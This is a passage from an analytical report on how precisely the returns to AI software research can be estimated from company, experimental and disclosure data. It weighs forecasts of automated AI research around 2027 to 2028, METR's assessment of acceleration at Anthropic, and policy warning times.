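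Compute figures can err in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.3 for OpenAI is for spending on compute, not the amount of computation. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that the computation AI hardware delivers per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Allowing for this raises total input growth from 1.15 to 1.33 and lowers r from 0.96 to 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is no standard price index for this correction, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not.

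The estimate of r also depends on which company is used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If research compute grows at the same rate as total compute, and Ho and Whitfill's assumptions about staff growth and the compute weight hold, r is 0.91 with Anthropic's rate and 1.08 with OpenAI's.

Other omissions barely change the estimate. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that companies spend heavily on training data, which the usual input series leave out. Scale AI and Surge AI, two data suppliers, each have revenue of around a billion dollars. Millidge guesses that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. If data spending had a weight of 10 per cent and grew 3.5-fold a year, including it would change r by less than 0.01.

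A missing input matters only if it grows much faster or slower than the others, as the compute for running AI researchers probably does. If that compute had a weight of 5 per cent and grew tenfold a year, including it would lower r from 0.96 to 0.91.

### From r to acceleration

For a fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one minus the compute weight of 0.67, which cuts it to a third. Even if r is known exactly, an error of 0.05 in the weight changes the corrected value by 0.05/0.33, or 15 per cent. If r is 3, the corrected value is 0.99, but a weight of 0.72 would make it 0.84 and a weight of 0.62 would make it 1.14. Ho and Whitfill's low and high estimates of the weight, 0.59 and 0.75, give 1.23 and 0.75. To keep the corrected value within 10 per cent of its true value, the margin in target (c), the weight would have to be accurate to about 0.03.

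Cunningham and colleagues point out that because the weights are shares of spending, they reflect what each company believes about the value of staff and compute. If a company is wrong about this every year, averaging will not remove the resulting error.

Multiplying by a fixed weight also assumes that compute's importance stays the same however scarce it becomes relative to researchers. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies replace one with the other. If it is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2 per cent more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for explosive growth depends on whether this elasticity is above or below 1.

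| Elasticity of substitution | Role of compute | What r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Researchers can replace it | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Its weight stays constant | 3, if the weight is 0.67 |
| Below 1 | It limits research effort | No value is high enough |

In the last case, explosive growth would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a negative β). Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

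The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, which made it possible to measure how strongly companies shifted towards it. The first model uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

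The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs, on the assumption that researchers must test ideas at that scale. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

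The two results lie on opposite sides of an elasticity of 1, the first 4.6 standard errors away and the second 6.3 (own calculation). Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu also report (0.66 and 0.42), each result is more than two standard errors from 1. The two models use almost the same data, so the contradiction comes from the choice of model. More observations could make both results look more certain without showing which model is right.

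Neither result deserves much confidence on its own. The first uses better data, but if its model were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the estimate. The second is fragile because Whitfill and Wu took the one figure they had for the ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The figure itself is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

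AI researchers might get round a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones to run, or learning more from small tests. If runs a thousandth of the full size predicted full-size results, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether growth is explosive. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs.

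Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company paused its efforts to train more capable models, each doubling of efficiency would halve the compute needed to train a model with current capabilities, so the same chips could run twice as many experiments. Researchers and experiments would then both grow in proportion to A, and the threshold for r would return to 1 whatever the elasticity of substitution. However, experiments on models with current capabilities may teach researchers less and less about how to build better ones.

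Epoch AI thinks the compute-bottleneck argument is suggestive but rests on shaky evidence, and that automated researchers could plausibly overcome the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

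An explosion also depends on conditions that r does not measure. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, AI must also take over new research tasks fast enough. Efficiency grows fast enough in 56 per cent of the paper's simulations, but both conditions hold in only 49 per cent. So even if r were above 1, the second condition would still fail about one time in eight (own arithmetic). On the other hand, Ord points out that the standard model describes AI that becomes cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so it may understate what AI could achieve by improving both.

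### When r itself changes

So far we have treated r as a constant, but there are good reasons to expect it to change. Some parts of AI software are close to a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which can only double in speed if it already reaches 50 per cent of the maximum. Research on such parts may bring fast gains for a while, but progress then depends on parts that are harder to improve.

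AI labour may also have different returns from human labour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed cost about 2,500 dollars of labour. The agents' result comes from a single run in mid-2026, and newer systems may do better. Still, it shows why a value of r measured on human researchers might not apply to the AI systems that replace them.

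Full automation would also take research far outside the range of the data. Leading companies have roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, whereas automation could quickly add millions of virtual researchers. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work could then delay an explosion. In the Jones law, this would appear as a fall in λ, which no amount of data on teams that double or triple each year could rule out. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stayed the same, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75.

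A gradual change in r biases the estimate even before automation. An estimate based on average growth over a period describes r at roughly the middle of that period. If r falls by 0.05 a year, a 20-year average is 0.5 too high for the present, and a 40-year average is 1.0 too high.

### How low can the error go?

Let B be the typical size of the fixed error in r after researchers have made the best corrections they can. If shocks to efficiency are permanent and unrelated to the fixed error, the two combine as

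total error of r = √(B² + σ²/(g_I²·T))

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the total cannot fall below B. Treating the estimates of 0.96 and 2.0, from threefold and tenfold efficiency growth, as the ends of a 95 per cent interval gives a B of 0.27. This value is cautiously low, since several other estimates lie outside that interval. The table uses it and two smaller values, with a σ of 0.5 and input growth of 1.15 (own calculation).

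| Years of data | No fixed error | B = 0.05 | B = 0.10 | B = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

If the fixed error B is 0.27, no number of years is enough to tell a true r of 1.5 from 1 with 80 per cent power, because that requires a total error of at most 0.18. Company data already cover about four years, and adding more years indefinitely would reduce the total error only from 0.35 to 0.27. The fixed error becomes larger than the error that shrinks with more data after (σ/(g_I·B))² years. That is less than three years if σ is 0.5 and about ten if σ is 1.

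Smaller fixed errors still cause long delays when the two values to be told apart are close. Telling returns of 1.2 from 1 requires 73 years of data instead of 37 if the fixed error B is 0.05, and is impossible if B is 0.10. Telling 1.5 from 1 requires 6.4 years instead of 5.9 if B is 0.05, and 8.6 years if B is 0.10.

If r also drifts at random, waiting can make the estimate worse. Suppose r changes by a random step of typical size d each year. Averaging over T years then adds d²·T/3 to the sum under the square root in the formula for the error in today's r. This term grows with time, so beyond a certain length, extending the series increases the total error. With a σ of 0.5, a d of 0.1 and no fixed error, the best length is about seven and a half years, and the total error is then 0.22, which is too large even for target (a). Telling 1.2 from 1 would be possible only if r drifted by no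 more than about 0.01 a year.

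## Would the answer come before AI research is automated?

The answer probably won't come first if automation arrives when the leading companies expect it. Their targets and forecasts cluster around 2028, when company data on research input and efficiency will cover about six years, compared with four today. Two more years of data would narrow the confidence interval for r by 18 per cent if shocks are permanent and by 46 per cent if they fade quickly. With permanent shocks and a plausible fixed error, the interval would narrow by only about 6 per cent. AI systems also already do some of the research, and the input series behind current estimates of r leave out their work.

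### The dates

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast automated AI research by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, extrapolate from METR's tests, which rate AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. The length of these tasks doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent pace continues, AI systems will complete projects that would take an expert several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative.

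Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gets an earlier date by extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does. By his estimate, Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, and automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year.

Anthropic's latest figure, for August 2026, is that AI led 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into several hundred types. Claude looked into how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it entirely by itself.

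OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These shares are rising quickly, but they are a poor basis for predicting when AI research will be automated. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through OpenAI's two figures reaches 90 per cent in early 2028 and 99 per cent in mid-2029. The same kind of curve through Anthropic's figures, 1 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August, reaches 90 per cent around the end of 2026 (own calculations). The companies measure different things, and two points aren't enough to determine where a curve will flatten.

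The strongest reason to expect a later date is that AI does much better on work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement, in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

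In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If choosing research directions remains a human job for another decade, researchers will have far more time to collect data.

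### How much narrower would the interval be?

The table shows how much narrower the interval would be at each date than it is now (own calculation). The calculation assumes that company data began in late 2022 and that research input keeps growing at its recent rate.

| Possible date of automation | Years of data | Slow rule | Fast rule | Slow rule with a fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (Todd) | 5 | 11% | 28% | 4% |
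| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 5.25 | 13% | 33% | 4% |
| Mid-2028 (Chan and colleagues) | 5.5 | 15% | 38% | 5% |
| End of 2028 (Clark) | 6 | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| End of 2036 (ten more years) | 14 | 47% | 85% | 14% |

The last column works with log r, because most of the disagreements over r are disagreements about ratios. Since r = g_A/g_I, efficiency growth that is 10 per cent too high makes r 10 per cent too high. The error in log r is therefore

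√(0.3² + σ²/(g_A²·T))

with σ = 0.5 and g_A = 1.1. The second term under the root is 0.052 after four years and 0.034 after six, so the total error falls from 0.376 to 0.353.

A fixed error of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of about 1.35 in r. If a 95 per cent interval for efficiency growth runs from threefold to tenfold, the fixed error is 0.19. If the interval starts at Gundlach's 1.6-fold growth instead, the fixed error is 0.40.

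In the most favourable case for waiting, luck is the only source of error. With permanent shocks and a σ of 0.5, distinguishing an r of 1.5 from 1 takes 5.9 years of data, so the answer would arrive in late 2028, after OpenAI's target date and shortly before Clark's. Distinguishing 1.2 from 1 would take until about 2060. If shocks correct themselves and λ is 1, it would take only until late 2029, which is still later than every forecast in the table.

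### AI labour enters the series

Later automation would help less than the table suggests, because research would already be partly automated in many of the extra years. Staff numbers and experimental compute measure research input well only if the average researcher's productivity stays about the same from year to year, and AI assistance changes it. If AI makes every researcher u times as productive, effective labour is u times the headcount. With a labour weight of 0.33, true log input is then 0.33·ln u higher than recorded.

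Suppose efficiency grows at 1.1 a year for three years and at 2.2 in the fourth, while recorded input grows at 1.15 throughout. The estimate of r depends on how much AI added to labour in the fourth year (own calculation):

| Labour multiplier reached in year four | Average growth of true input | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.03 |
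| 40 | 1.45 | 0.95 |

Leaving out AI labour would thus overstate r, by about 0.17 if the multiplier is 10. This error is smaller than the disagreement over efficiency growth, but it will grow as AI does more of the work. It could also mislead people at a bad time, because the recorded ratio would rise just as automation advanced, whatever the true r.

The published shares of work are not enough to calculate the multiplier. If AI did 26 per cent of the work without taking any human time and had no effect on the rest, researchers would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI's help with the work that people still lead could explain some of the difference, and staff may also overestimate their gains.

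A randomised trial gives a firmer but narrower measurement. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models are four or five months apart, so AI raised labour productivity on this task by roughly 1.5 log units a year (own calculation). OpenAI's headcount grew by 0.85 log units a year. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work where AI helps most.

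Researchers can also estimate how much AI has multiplied research labour by working backwards from the pace of progress, as Cotra does. Suppose AI has doubled the growth of overall capabilities. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs, so software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep growing to sustain it, and Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

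Others get very different numbers from the same kind of reasoning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It puts the speedup needed at about eight times under another group's model, and Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times. If these speedups multiply labour by the same amounts, progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.43, 0.33 or 0.19 respectively (own calculation).

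However, working backwards from the speed of progress to the amount of AI labour cannot help estimate r. This method assumes how progress responds to labour, which is part of what r measures, so the resulting estimate would largely reproduce that assumption. Estimating r requires a measure of AI labour that does not depend on how fast the models improve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too (own calculation). An analyst who overlooks the extra compute would therefore credit AI with too much of the gain.

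### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how far the automation of AI research has gone comes from a team that METR placed inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

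The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. As with r, the choice of method matters more than the statistical error.

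One such choice is when to start the faster period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier calculation by Anthropic in which growth rose 1.86-fold if the faster period began with the model Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with the later Opus 4.6. With only a few models in the faster period, one strong release can largely determine its estimated growth rate.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but calls this judgement very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Tadepalli allows for a matching rise in research compute and calculates that AI's share is below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence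 had several plausible interpretations.

Acceleration can also happen without automation. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. AI was doing little of the research then. METR's baseline period begins at about the same time, so the recent doubling is in addition to that earlier acceleration.

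### Could acceleration itself be the answer?

The years to 2028 may well be unusually informative. When shocks are permanent, the precision of r depends on the total growth in research input, and AI labour could make that input grow much faster. If true input grew at 2.3 a year in 2027 and 2028, double the recent rate, the interval would narrow by 39 per cent under the slow rule instead of 18 per cent. With the fixed error of 0.3, and efficiency growth also doubling, it would narrow by 12 per cent instead of 6 (own calculation). A sudden rise in input would also help to separate λ from β.

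A more direct argument is that r matters only for predicting whether AI progress will speed itself up. If progress is already speeding up, mainly because of AI, we may not need r. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The pace also surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

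This evidence should raise our estimate of how strongly progress responds to research labour, but it is much less informative about r. Under the Jones law, extra input speeds up progress at first whether r is 0.5 or 2. Suppose a one-off jump in AI labour doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and all inputs then return to growing at 1.15 a year. With λ = 0.6, efficiency growth a year later would be only a third above its old rate for any value of r (own calculation). To keep progress at twice its old pace, total input must eventually grow twice as fast as before, which is also true for any r.

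A year of doubled progress therefore suggests that AI labour has kept rising, but it doesn't show that software gains alone would keep it rising if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak for that, though it is strengthening.

The most direct test would come after full automation, with the stock of chips held fixed, but even that would take time. If β = 0.4, r = 1.5 and efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the pace of progress would take about 17 months to double. Efficiency would rise by 3.5 log units in that time, compared with 2.7 at a constant pace. With σ = 0.5, chance alone would typically add or subtract 0.6, so the difference of 0.8 would still not be clear (own calculation).

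Measurement may also become harder as these tests become more urgent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Faster growth in AI labour adds information about r only if researchers measure that growth accurately.

### How often would new data change the picture?

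A decision-maker may need less precision than a scientific study. Suppose it is enough for the probability that r exceeds 1 to rise above 90 per cent or fall below 10 per cent. The chance that new data would do this can be worked out in five steps (own calculation).

1. Start with Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly over log r. Its mean is ln 1.2, or 0.182, and its standard deviation is 2·ln 3/√12, or 0.634. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives r a 61 per cent chance of exceeding 1.
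2. Add two years of data. Luck contributes an error of 0.5/(1.1·√2) = 0.321 to log r. Combined with the fixed error of 0.3, this makes 0.440.
3. Combine the prior and the data by adding their precisions, 1/0.634² + 1/0.440² ≈ 7.66. The new standard deviation is 1/√7.66, or 0.361.
4. The probability that r exceeds 1 passes 90 per cent if the new mean of log r is above 1.28 × 0.361 = 0.463. It falls below 10 per cent if the new mean is below −0.463.
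5. Before the data arrive, the new mean could turn out higher or lower than 0.182, with a standard deviation of √(0.634² − 0.361²) = 0.521. It has a 30 per cent chance of ending up above 0.463 and an 11 per cent chance of ending up below −0.463.

The total is about 40 per cent. That makes two years of data look quite valuable, but the figure applies to someone who has not yet used any data from the series. Each further year adds much less:

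| Years of data added to the prior | Chance of ending above 90% | Chance of ending below 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 34% | 14% | 47% |
| 6 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| No limit | 39% | 18% | 56% |

Two more years of data would add little for someone who has already taken account of the existing four, because the new data would have the same fixed error. If that person now gives r a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 1, the next two years would typically move that estimate to somewhere between 48 and 72 per cent. The chance of it moving outside the range of 10 to 90 per cent is below one in a thousand. The 40 per cent figure would apply again to a new series whose fixed error was unrelated to the errors in existing estimates.

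The calculation also assumes that analysts can convert the data into Davidson and Houlden's version of r, which holds experimental compute fixed, without adding error. That assumption is optimistic because the compute weight is uncertain.

Whether a change in the probability matters depends on the decision. A precaution with few drawbacks, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, might be worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent. Two more years of data would have only an 11 per cent chance of lowering the probability to the point where the precaution was no longer worthwhile. A burdensome limit on AI research might make sense only above 90 per cent, and the same data would have a 30 per cent chance of changing that decision.

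### How much warning does policy need?

Chan and colleagues argue that many safeguards, from new laws to physical defences, take years to put in place, so governments that wait for dangerous capabilities to appear will start too late. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Work on a safeguard that takes two years to build and has to be ready by mid-2028 should have started by mid-2026. Better estimates of r from 2027 and 2028 could still affect whether governments activate it, but would come too late for the decision to start building it.

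Anthropic's safety policy shows how slowly evidence can lead to a public judgement. The company meets one of the policy's thresholds if it observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic published a document saying that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

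That difference from 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected rather than the effects it had observed. By then nearly four months had passed since mid-July, and on the recent trend the length of tasks that AI can complete would have more than doubled.

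There is a case for preparing even if r is below 1, because full automation would add a very large workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Suppose research labour rises only 100-fold, with λ = 0.6 and r = 0.8, and needs no extra compute for experiments. Progress would slow from then on, but the first year would still bring almost eight years' worth of gains at the old pace. If experimental compute has a weight of 0.67 and stays fixed, the first year would bring only about a year and a half's worth (own calculation). In the first year after automation, the role of compute could therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

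Preparing has drawbacks too. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow research could misuse it by exempting a favoured company, and that delay would postpone AI's benefits. These objections apply most strongly to strict limits on research and much less to reporting rules, emergency plans and outside audits, which would also supply some of the data that estimates of r now lack.

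## Could better data replace more years?

Better data could replace more years in reducing some of the errors. If AI companies disclosed exactly how fast their software efficiency is growing, the error in r would shrink by about 65 per cent, whereas two more years of the present series would remove only about 6 per cent. Adding more companies to the data would help much less, because most of the chance variation in their progress is common to all of them. Experiments could test whether AI researchers could make progress without more compute, which the historical record leaves open. The conversions to r, error sizes and sample sizes below are this report's own calculations.

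### What companies could disclose

Cunningham and colleagues list three big unknowns that company data could resolve. The first is how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, which outsiders cannot estimate well without the training compute of models released since 2024. The second is how the companies split research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. The third is how much AI contributes to research, for example its share of technical advances.

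Most of the uncertainty in r comes from efficiency growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts efficiency growth between 0.42 and 2.02 a year, and the growth of research staff between 0.64 and 1.15. If these are 95 per cent intervals, they contribute standard errors of 0.40 and 0.15 to log r, or 0.43 combined.

| What companies disclose | Remaining error in log r | Reduction |
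|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.43 | – |
| Exact growth of research staff | 0.40 | 6% |
| Efficiency growth, with half the present error | 0.25 | 42% |
| Exact efficiency growth | 0.15 | 65% |

Distinguishing an r of 1.5 from 1 requires an error in log r of at most 0.145, so exact efficiency figures alone would almost meet target (a). Distinguishing 1.2 from 1 requires an error of at most 0.065, which would take exact efficiency figures and very good staff figures.

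Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and rate how hard each would be to collect. Four of them bear directly on r:

- The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score gives efficiency growth. A good estimate may require a company to train extra models that it never releases.
- The number of researchers, leaving out product and business staff, gives the growth of human labour.
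- A breakdown of compute by activity shows how fast experiments and AI labour are growing.
- Compute's share of research spending gives the compute weight. Companies already track this spending for budgets and taxes.

The last measure would improve the correction for a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill's range for the compute weight, 0.59 to 0.75, adds an error of about 0.13 to the logarithm of the corrected r. Exact accounts would remove most of that error, but not the error that arises if companies misjudge what compute is worth to them.

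The breakdown of compute is the most sensitive of the four, because it shows competitors how a company does its research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Totals would be enough to estimate r, which depends on growth rates and not on any one company's level. Accuracy is a harder problem, because companies would collect the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outsiders would therefore need to check the figures.

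The compute used to run AI researchers is becoming the most urgent gap in the data. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August. If AI labour costs a company half as much as its salaries and grows tenfold a year, leaving it out would make r about 14 per cent too high, an error about as large as the one from staff growth.

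However, a published data series doesn't by itself show why the numbers changed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Researchers were using the company's coding agent more, but they also had more compute, so we can't tell from the figure which of the two caused the record.

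### Five labs are worth little more than one

Another way to get more data without waiting is to combine the records of several labs. Five labs would provide five times as much information as one only if their luck were independent. It isn't, because their researchers read the same papers and move between labs, so a breakthrough at one soon raises efficiency at the others.

Suppose n labs have luck of the same size, and c is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times the variance for one lab. The n labs are therefore worth

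n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With five labs and a correlation of 0.8, which is an assumption, the result is 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation c | Value of five labs | Value of any number of labs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If c is 0.8, using data from five labs instead of one reduces the standard error by only 8 per cent. If shocks are also permanent and σ is 0.5, distinguishing an r of 1.5 from an r of 1 would take 5.0 years of data from all five labs, compared with 5.9 years from one. For an r of 1.2, the time would fall from 37 years to 31. An error that affects every lab equally, such as a benchmark that overstates progress, has a correlation of 1, so adding labs wouldn't reduce it.

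Comparing labs cancels the luck they share, but it also cancels most of the growth in research input. Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. With a compute weight of 0.67 and equal staff growth, the growth rates of their research inputs differ by only 0.19 a year. An estimate based on that difference would have almost four times the standard error of an estimate from one lab. It would probably also be too low, because a lab that invests less can copy some of what the other discovers.

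Other fields, such as computer vision, are less affected by the chance events that affect progress in language models, but they may have a different r. If the true values of log r have a standard deviation of 0.2 across fields, an average over three other fields would typically miss the value for language models by about 0.23, even with perfect data from all three.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

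Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now more worthwhile. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. Random assignment removes a bias in company records, where a lab may buy more compute because its research is already going well.

Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this is expensive and offer two cheaper substitutes. One is to use AI labour in place of human labour. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If λ is 0.6 and compute has a constant weight of 0.67, the correct answers are 15, 32 and 52 per cent. If compute is a strict bottleneck, doubling the researchers alone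 adds nothing. Three accurate answers would give both λ and the compute weight, which smooth historical data cannot separate, but managers may not know the answers.

Besides its price, AI labour has the advantage that an experimenter can multiply it many times over. Suppose half of the teams in a trial get extra AI labour while every team has the same compute. The table shows how many teams the trial needs for 80 per cent power to distinguish a constant compute weight from a strict bottleneck, assuming the pace of progress varies between teams by 0.5 log units.

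| AI labour in the treated teams | Rise in pace if compute has a constant weight | Rise if compute is a strict bottleneck | Teams needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15% | 0 | about 420 |
| 4 times | 32% | 0 | about 100 |
| 16 times | 73% | 0 | about 26 |

A trial of 26 teams could therefore help answer a question on which two models of nearly the same company data lead to opposite answers. It would not reach target (c), which requires knowing the compute weight to within about 0.03 and would take thousands of teams. A short trial also can't show whether extra labour keeps helping after the teams have used up the ideas that need little compute to test.

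Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The answer affects r directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models, which correspond to an r of 0.35 and 0.80. The test is to train old and new methods at several sizes and see whether the gap in the compute they need widens with size. For each method, a series of runs that increases compute tenfold each time and ends at 1 per cent of the largest models' compute would take about 1.1 per cent of that compute in total. The conclusion would still have to hold over another 100-fold increase in compute. Ho and Whitfill concede that only a few companies could afford to check it at full size.

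Their third proposal is to separate better data from better algorithms. A simple way would be to train an old and a new model design on both an old and a new data set. Efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, compared with threefold for initial training as a whole, so up to 0.55 of an r of 0.96 could come from better data. The effect on a feedback loop would depend on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in initial training was probably a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, and AI could do some of that work.

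Ho and Whitfill warn that researchers could interpret even good experimental results with a flawed model, and more money wouldn't fix that. Measuring λ precisely with teams of ten doesn't show what λ would be for a million AI researchers.

### A small field with nearly complete records

Chess provides a good record of effort and progress, but the NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The task and hardware stay the same, so the fall in training time measures software efficiency without needing a benchmark scale or an estimate of anyone's compute. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

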